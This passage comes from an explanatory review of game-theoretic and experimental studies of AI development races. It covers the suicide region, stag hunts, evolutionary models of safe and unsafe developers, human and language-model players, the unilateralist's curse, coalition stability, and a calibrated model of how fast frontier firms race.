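Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, and a 92 per cent chance that it will race whatever happens. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop on the same date, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, the agreement fails because each firm would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop. Below 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile because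 a rational rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make a race more dangerous, although a large improvement makes it safer.

### The suicide region

Greater danger encourages restraint in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. David Tan reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, dated December 2025 and revised in May 2026. In his model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

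Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A player prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

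Suppose deployment costs 10, has an 80 per cent chance of success, and would cost each player 200 if it failed. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. If V is 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40, so each player would rather lead. If failure would cost each player 400 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 112.5, so a worse disaster widens the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss.

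Both players would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −18 or −40. Tan's comparison excludes that outcome because the follower's payoff assumes its rival has already deployed. He explicitly treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, not as a choice a player could influence. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

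The size of the disaster matters again as soon as the rival might hold back. Suppose that, if one player waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and that both get 0 if the rival holds back too. Waiting then has an expected cost of q(1 − π)D, so deploying first is better only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

With V = 40 and D = 200, a player should deploy first only if it thinks its rival is more than 45 per cent likely to deploy. If D doubles to 400, that threshold rises to 72.5 per cent. A worse disaster therefore deters deployment unless the rival is sure to deploy anyway. Tan's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because it assumes the rival is certain to deploy, whereas their firms slow down expecting a rival to respond.

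Tan's assumption is most plausible near the end of a race. He argues that reliable monitoring would let a leader take its time while its rival was far from deploying. But a player that saw its rival about to deploy might launch an unsafe system first, because it would have no later chance to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, profits rise smoothly with capability and there is no finish line, so a firm always has time to react. If one deployment could settle the race for good, a firm might not be able to respond in time even if it saw that deployment coming.

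The models also differ on whether a smaller AI disaster would slow the race. Tan predicts it would not, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster would make restraint easier to sustain if it led firms to expect a higher hazard.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think racing is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a state only months behind on AGI might never catch up, and that breaking out of any treaty would be too easy. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence works because a state can build weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A state that held back would therefore have nothing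 to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China," according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

The post replies to Ash with a short calculation. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and doom, the loss of control over the winner's AI, is worth −C. Doom happens with probability p if anyone builds, and nothing changes if nobody does. Against a rival that pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pC and pausing is worth 0. Building is therefore better only if

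p < W/(W + C).

The game is a stag hunt when the risk of doom is above a certain limit. Ash's figure of 50 per cent for this limit is correct if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the limit falls to 10 per cent. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning almost as much as they feared doom, for example because advanced AI could greatly extend their life. That would bring the limit back towards 50 per cent.

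If the rival builds, however, the same calculation favours building at any probability of doom below 100 per cent. Building is worth −pC, since the two sides are equally likely to win, while pausing is worth −(1 − p)W − pC. The expected cost of doom, pC, appears in both values and cancels out, as in Tan's model. The post and Tan therefore agree on how to respond to a rival that is certain to build, but differ over whether a developer should assume that its rival is certain to build.

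Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that supporters of a race already accept: that artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act mainly to survive. If so, they argue, rivals would have reason to attack a project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home. Both sides should therefore prefer that neither builds it.

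In one illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so the agreement would not need perfect verification. But this conclusion depends on how much more a state gains from mutual restraint than from racing alone, and the numbers are not estimates of what states would actually gain or lose.

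Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it regards as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if doing so, or a wider agreement, brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

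Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think that case is unrealistic. They argue that racing can persuade a rival that it must race too, so predicting a race can be self-fulfilling. In 2025, they also argued that no real race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems, researchers moving between countries and the number of frontier models released with open weights. That evidence dates from 2025 and does not show how a rival would respond to restraint now.

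*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The type of game depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be and how far one state is ahead of the other. If the harm is great enough, both pause whatever the other does. At lower levels of harm, both may pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind tries to overtake it. When the harm is small compared with the advantage of winning, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level.

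Fudenberg and Koh's model with adjustable speeds can show the effect of letting firms observe each other. Suppose the two firms had to choose once, permanently, between racing and pacing. With the same values as before and a constant hazard above the threshold, their payoffs would be as follows.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race alone | Pace alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
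| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

The game changes at the same two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma only because neither can observe the other's actions and respond. If both can, pacing becomes an equilibrium. The dilemma returns if progress stays hidden for longer than 0.61 units of time.

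The race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma, but it need not be one. Aschenbrenner's warning about breaking out of a treaty is the stronger part of the case for racing, because hidden progress can make restraint unsustainable where it could otherwise have lasted. Ash's claim that the chance of catastrophe must be well above 50 per cent is weaker, since it assumes that the harm from catastrophe is not much greater than the benefit of winning.

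Nobody has measured the effective hazard of the real race, but statements by the firms' leaders offer a clue. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that outcome but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Firms in a deadlock would prefer to race, and a firm in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would race if it were sure that its rivals would pause. Hassabis's answer fits neither case, although he gave up nothing by saying it.

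*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate, however slowly the firms move. Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need the most capable models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. If pacing cut the safety rate from 0.5 to 0.2, the hazard needed to sustain pacing would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. At a hazard of 0.7, firms that could otherwise have sustained pacing would race.

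The model also leaves out any third developer. Even if two firms watched each other closely and kept their arrangement, a third that ignored them could still push the frontier past the threshold.

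## What happens when careful and careless developers compete

A third developer that ignores an arrangement between two careful firms may win, and others may imitate it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues studied how careless conduct spreads, using evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread through a population. The developers in their model copy whoever is earning more, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms work out their best reply to a rival.

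### A race in which developers copy success

Two developers at a time, drawn from a population of 100, race to complete W development steps. At each step, a developer plays SAFE, which costs c and advances the developer at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and advances it at speed s > 1. A developer that always plays UNSAFE therefore finishes in W/s rounds. In each round, the two developers share a small income, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and the two split it if they tie.

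A developer that plays UNSAFE throughout has probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. One that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. Customers or regulators may also find out about unsafe work in a given round, and the developer then loses that round's income.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies:

- Always safe: play SAFE in every round.
- Always unsafe: play UNSAFE in every round.
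- Conditionally safe: play SAFE in the first round, then copy the rival's previous move.

A developer occasionally compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The bigger the gap, the more likely it is to switch. Sometimes a developer tries a strategy at random.

### When unsafe conduct spreads

In a short race, the prize is much larger than both the income from each round and the cost of safety. The table gives payoffs per round for this case when UNSAFE is one and a half times as fast as SAFE. The payoffs are scaled so that winning the whole prize at the safe speed equals 1.

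| Risk of disaster (p) | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | What usually spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Safe |

At a risk of 60 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If half the population is unsafe, safe developers get an average payoff of 0.25 and unsafe ones get 0.45, so safe developers switch. Once they have all switched, everyone gets 0.30, less than the 0.50 they would get if all were safe.

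At 70 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival now does better by being safe. Unsafe conduct still tends to spread, because against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a safe developer's average payoff is 0.25 and an unsafe developer's is 0.34. At 90 per cent, the unsafe developer's average falls to 0.11 and safe conduct usually takes over.

Two thresholds separate these cases. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

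p > 1 − 1/s,

but safe conduct usually spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. It runs from 33 to 78 per cent when s is 1.5, and from 67 to 89 per cent when s is 3. Below the zone, unsafe conduct spreads and the developers earn more from it.

That last result depends on averaging payoffs per round, which makes winning the same prize in two thirds of the time count as one and a half times the gain. If the prize were worth the same whenever it was won, two safe developers would always do better than two unsafe ones, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 67 per cent.

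The upper threshold rises with the number of developers in each race. When s is 1.5, it is 78 per cent with two developers, 88 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five, while the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

### Retaliation and sanctions

Conditional safety does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round, then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, so it loses the prize just as an always-safe developer would. Retaliation can work in Fudenberg and Koh's model because that race has no finish line.

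In a long race the prize is far off, so the income from each round matters more. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no chance that anyone discovers unsafe work, conditionally safe developers tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passes 25 per cent, whereas always-safe developers need a risk above 64 per cent. Conditional safety does well because it falls behind unsafe rivals in only one round. But the payoffs also overstate its success, because a conditional developer that has switched to UNSAFE collects the unsafe income without running any risk of disaster.

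Discovery makes a larger difference. If unsafe work has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered in each round, always-safe developers displace unsafe ones at any level of risk, even without retaliating. If AI competition has no finish line, as an article in Lawfare argues, the real race would be closer to this long version. Careful developers could then survive on ordinary sales, provided customers can tell who is careful.

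*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) tests sanctions in short races, where retaliation fails. A safe developer slows an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but also loses some speed itself. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both of them, the unsafe developer never collects the prize, and safe conduct usually spreads throughout the dilemma zone. When risk is low, the same sanctions can hold back development that would have left the developers better off. Safe developers can avoid this drawback by instead sharing knowledge or staff to speed one another up.

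### When everyone bears the risk

In the 2019 model, a disaster hits only the developer that played UNSAFE. That fits a failed product but not a catastrophe, so Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster destroys the safe rival's earnings too. This changed almost nothing in short races, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has hardly any earnings to destroy.

Suppose instead that a disaster wiped out every developer's earnings. The risk would then reduce all expected payoffs in the same proportion, whether developers were safe or unsafe. Before that reduction, an unsafe developer gets 1.5 against a safe rival, while a safe one gets 0.5. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer gets 0.75 and a safe one gets nothing. Unsafe developers would therefore stay ahead at any level of risk, including the 90 per cent at which safe conduct usually wins when the risk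 is private. A private risk restrains unsafe developers by making them less successful than safe ones, which a shared risk does not do.

A developer that weighs its own interests might still show restraint, because its carelessness would add to a danger it also faces. Developers that only copy what succeeds cannot learn this until a disaster happens, and before then careless developers look better run.

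Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, which leaves out harm to the public. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe developers together earn 1.20, while two safe ones earn 1.00. If a race between unsafe developers has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that does outsiders more than 1.00 of harm, society is better off with the safe pair. The paper's advice to encourage risk-taking when risks are low, even in long races, therefore holds only if the damage stays within the industry.

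### A few highly connected developers

In the original model, any developer can race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed developers on a network. Each developer races and copies only its neighbours, and adds up its payoffs from all its races.

The results barely changed when every developer had four neighbours. The researchers then built networks of 1,000 developers that averaged four connections but included a few hubs with many more. Unsafe conduct became much less common there in short races within the dilemma zone.

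The payoffs at a risk of 60 per cent may explain why. An unsafe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 50 × 0.60 = 30 per round, but its income drops to 15 once its neighbours copy it. A safe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 25 and keeps earning that amount as they copy it. The effect depends on hubs earning more in total because they compete in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement disappeared.

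They also made some developers always play SAFE, starting with the best connected. In a short race with a 50 per cent risk of disaster, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe conduct among everyone else. Converting moderately connected developers added less, and the benefit soon levelled off. In a long race, one developer who always played SAFE (0.1 per cent of the population) at the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where developers would have earned more by taking risks.

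These results are the most favourable evidence for leadership by a committed few, but they have limits. In an evenly connected population, making 10 per cent of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. In short races on unequal networks, committed developers also failed when they were too few, even with extra speed or funding. Unequal connections did not help near the bottom of the dilemma zone, where the risk is lowest.

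The handful of firms at the AI frontier all compete with one another, so they resemble an evenly connected population more than a network of hubs. A leading firm is more like a hub to the many smaller developers that compete in some of its markets. In this model, it would influence them only by being visibly successful while staying safe. Determining whether real rivals have matched or undercut a leader's limits requires historical evidence.

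### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment, and included 338 in their main analysis. Participants were paired, and each played a company in the game described earlier.

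Choosing SAFE moved a player's company forward one step, and choosing UNSAFE moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, and players who tied split it. Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE.

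The researchers preregistered a comparison between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, expecting players to choose UNSAFE less often at 90. Players chose it about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose UNSAFE 64 per cent of the time. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

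Self-interested players would have behaved differently. The researchers analysed the three strategies from the 2019 model and a fourth that starts with UNSAFE and then copies the rival. Always playing SAFE was never an equilibrium, because a rival could play UNSAFE once, play SAFE from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that single move carries a risk of less than 7 per cent. At a maximum of 90 per cent, conditional safety became the only equilibrium. A conditionally safe player stays half a step behind an unsafe rival, and losers never face the setback. In an evolutionary version of the game, at the researchers' reference settings, UNSAFE choices fell from 98 per cent to 2 per cent as the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent, but real players showed no such fall.

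Players did respond to each other. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose UNSAFE were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This pattern held up in the researchers' other analyses and is consistent with people being willing to be safe only while their rival is.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen SAFE, a player's odds of choosing UNSAFE were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. After a player had chosen UNSAFE against a SAFE rival, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more UNSAFE play. The researchers looked for these patterns after their registered predictions failed, and the patterns are correlations between moves that all depend on the race so far.

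The participants were also playing for only a few pounds, and one player's recklessness could not cause a disaster for anyone else. The experiment is useful evidence that unsafe conduct encourages more of it, but it cannot show how people would treat a danger they all shared.

### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with seven language models, each of which played copies of itself. The table compares six of them with the human participants on how often they chose UNSAFE in the first five rounds and what best predicted their later choices.

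| Player | UNSAFE choices | Best predictor of an UNSAFE choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was high. People differed from each other much more than most of the models differed from race to race.

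Telling the models that their company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. These results do not refute the prediction that larger races are less safe, because the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players.

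Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that required updating the state of the race. Such a model may choose UNSAFE without having worked out that it is behind. The check covered only this model, and larger ones may do better. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of how instructions shape a model's play than of what AI companies would do.

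### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can cause harm through honest mistakes as well as through carelessness that gives them a competitive advantage. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about it.

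Suppose that releasing a certain model would do serious harm, and that each developer able to release it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of a harmful release is 10 per cent. With N developers whose mistakes are independent, it is

1 − 0.9ᴺ,

which comes to 41 per cent for five developers and 88 per cent for twenty. No developer has become any less careful.

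Matthew Barnett argues that developers move at different speeds because they disagree about the risks, not because competition traps them. Even if he is right about their motives, the curse would still apply, because the most optimistic developer would set the pace and is the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer can correct for this if it knows what the others think. Suppose a release is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and each of five developers independently judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If one thinks the release is safe and four think it is harmful, the chance that it is harmful is above 99 per cent, so the one who thinks it is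 safe should defer to the others.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage agents from acting alone in such cases. If the five developers released a model only when at least three judged it safe, the chance of releasing a harmful one would fall from 41 per cent to about 1 per cent. This would work only if they shared their judgements honestly and followed the majority.

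An online post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. Agents who know they are fallible can be more cautious from the start. In the example, five developers could bring the total risk back to 10 per cent if each cut its own chance of error to about 2 per cent. If they relied on the same evidence, their mistakes would tend to coincide, which would also weaken the curse. Neither remedy works on a developer that is overconfident or does not care. If one of the five has a 50 per cent chance of releasing the harmful model, the total risk is at least 50 per cent, however careful the other four are.

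How much the leading firms' caution helps therefore depends on how many other developers could release a harmful model. Suppose each developer able to release one has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, and three leaders then reduce their own chance to zero. If five developers are able to, including the leaders, the risk that at least one does falls from 41 to 19 per cent. If twenty are able to, it falls only from 88 to 83 per cent.

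Caution by a few leading developers reduces harm least when a single act is enough to cause the harm and many others can perform it. For example, once any developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons, nobody can recall the copies. Caution helps more when each careless developer adds its own share of harm, because a developer that holds back removes its share. When only the leaders can build a dangerous system, their caution can prevent its release until a less cautious developer catches up.

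## What is gained when only some firms slow down

A group of developers can reduce a shared danger by holding back together, even if the rest carry on. The benefit depends on how many firms join, and each firm has a reason to let others hold back instead.

### Why large coalitions unravel

In the earlier example, each of five developers gains 3 by cutting corners. This causes 10 in harm, but the developer bears only 2 of it, so all five cut corners. If three of them act as one, they consider their combined share of the harm, which is 6 each time one of them cuts corners. That is more than the gain of 3, so all three stop. The other two continue, and total harm falls from 50 to 20.

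The table shows what happens with coalitions of each size.

| Members | Total harm | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | – | −7 | – |
| 2 | 30 | −6 | −3 | −7 |
| 3 | 20 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 10 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

A member of the three-firm coalition gets −4 but would get −3 by leaving, because the other two would still find it worthwhile to hold back. Coalitions of four and five break up for the same reason. Only a two-firm coalition lasts, because if either member left, the other would go back to cutting corners and both would get −7 instead of −6. No outsider wants to join the pair, because it would then get −4 instead of −3. Total harm is therefore 30, although all five firms would be better off in a coalition of all five.

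A coalition lasts only if it would collapse when any one member left, so full restraint can be more stable when firms gain less from it. If the gain from cutting corners were 9 instead of 3, holding back would benefit the members only if all five firms joined, so none could leave without ending the coalition. The full coalition would last, but it would raise each firm's payoff only from −1 to 0. When the gain is 3, full restraint would raise each firm's payoff by 7, but it falls apart because one firm can leave without ending the coalition.

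Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied the same problem among countries that share an environmental resource and have no outside authority to enforce a treaty. One of Barrett's models determines who signs, what the treaty requires and how non-signatories act. In the other, countries deal with one another indefinitely and can punish a cheat, but only with punishments they would not later agree to drop. In both models, agreements do little good when many countries share the resource. Fudenberg and Koh's threat to race forever might fail Barrett's test for punishments, because after a breach both firms would earn more by going back to pacing.

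A small coalition makes less difference in a large field. If each careless act lowered every developer's payoff by 2, however many developers there were, the lasting coalition would still have only two members. In a field of twenty, the other eighteen would continue to act carelessly. The AI frontier has only a few firms, so Barrett's result is less discouraging for them than for their many followers.

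If the three firms had merged or signed an enforceable contract, none could leave, and total harm would stay at 20. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a new climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. The three-firm coalition in the example fails because participation is not enforced, so a firm can decline to join without breaking a promise.

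### Where the gain from speed comes from

The coalition example assumes a private gain from carelessness. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) worked out what might produce such a gain in a race for speed, and how much slower firms would go under a common rule that limits all of them.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three firms chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Each also uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever they choose.

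Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the hazard at every later level of capability, so a firm that slows down knows more when it reaches each dangerous level. But it also spends longer at each level, which prolongs the hazard from having capable models in use. That hazard is half of the total in Gan's main case. The other half comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows.

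A catastrophe at any firm wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, each firm keeps its ordinary value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a firm's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A firm one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Firms therefore have two reasons to go faster than they would under a common rule. First, a firm that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, an effect Gan calls the contest. Second, it adds to a danger that all three firms face but counts only its own third of the expected loss, an effect known as the hazard externality.

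Gan compares these incentives using the "value of a month", V, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. V is high when firms spend heavily on research and falls as they slow down. Under a common rule, delay costs the firms only the wait for their profits, so they slow down until

V = r,

where r is the monthly discount rate. Racing firms stop slowing down much earlier, when

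V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ (κ is kappa). The hazard externality changes the first term from r to Nr, and the contest adds the second term. In the main case, N is 3, r is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The first term is then 0.75 per cent a month, and the contest adds 7.5 percentage points. Racing firms therefore refuse a month's delay unless it removes about 33 times as much hazard as it would need to under a common rule.

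The table gives the results.

| Case | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three firms, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three firms, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
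| Two firms race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five firms race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research at first. Firms still get through takeoff under it because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so 0.06 per cent of the final amount exceeds all the computing power they started with. Few governments or investors would accept a delay of more than four years, and a rule limited to 12 months leaves the risk at 47 per cent.

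Removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if firms already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. When Gan lowered the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75 to 25 per cent, the contest's average share fell to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality became the larger cause.

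### One firm slowing down alone

Gan then held one firm to a lower research share and let the other two choose their best response. With all three racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

| Research share of the restrained firm | Rivals' research share | Risk if one firm slows | Risk if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one firm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
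| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one firm out of three slows down alone, the risk falls by a little less than a third as much as it would under the common rule. Most of this reduction comes from the firm no longer adding its own share of the hazard. With the deepest cut, the risk would fall to about 61 per cent if the rivals did not react, but they also slow down, which brings it to 57. They slow down because, with one firm effectively out of the contest, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to about a half, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe.

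If one of three firms slows down slightly, the other two also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a firm's ordinary value, and they speed up if it is worth less. With five firms, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times that value for rivals to slow down. Modest restraint by one firm is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more firms.

The benefit of slowing down alone also depends on each firm adding separately to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced AI creates danger, so a firm that stopped would reduce the danger only until its rivals passed it.

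A firm that wants to slow down has to cut its research deeply. In Gan's calibration, halving a firm's research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays its arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. Research has diminishing returns in the model, with four times the computing power giving only twice the pace, so halving the share cuts the pace at any given moment by about 29 per cent. That alone would stretch 18 months to about 25. But computing power keeps growing during the delay, and research capacity doubles every year even at a fixed share. The arrival time T, in months, therefore satisfies

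2^(T/12) = 1 + √2 × (2^(18/12) − 1),

which gives 22.1. Even a firm that cut its research by nine tenths would arrive after about 33 months.

Devoting more computing power to safety does not have the same effect as slowing down. If every firm raised the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing firms would put all the rest into research, and the risk would fall to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but lets each firm choose its own speed, would not slow the race.

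### Publishing every finding

If all three firms in Gan's model published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without any limit on their research. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each firm's research would also advance the technology at all three, so each would weigh the full danger against the full gain in time.

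Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. A delay before publication gives the publishing firm a head start, private research gives it unpublished results to use in the race, and rivals abroad can read whatever it publishes. The model also defines catastrophe as losing control of AI and leaves out deliberate misuse. A firm that published instructions for building a more capable AI system would also be giving them to people who want to do harm.

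This result is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities can make races more dangerous. The teams in Armstrong's model learn how far ahead a rival is but cannot use its work, whereas Gan's firms share the work itself and therefore the lead.

### Inputs and limits of the calibration

Gan's model takes two inputs, the 18 months of racing and the 75 per cent risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on research, then set κ so that this share is each firm's best choice. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the rate at which safety research produces results are also assumed or fitted to assumptions. The calibration therefore shows how much difference a common rule or one firm's restraint would make if those assumptions held, but it cannot show how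 fast firms really race or that the contest is what drives them.

The calibration fails when no value of κ makes a research share of 50 per cent the firms' best choice. This happens if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. In a nine-month takeoff, for example, a firm whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better to slow almost to a stop or to race at full speed. The calibration also fails if more than about 79 per cent of the hazard comes from having capable models in use, since delay then mainly prolongs the danger, or if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 per cent (Gan assumed 40 per cent).

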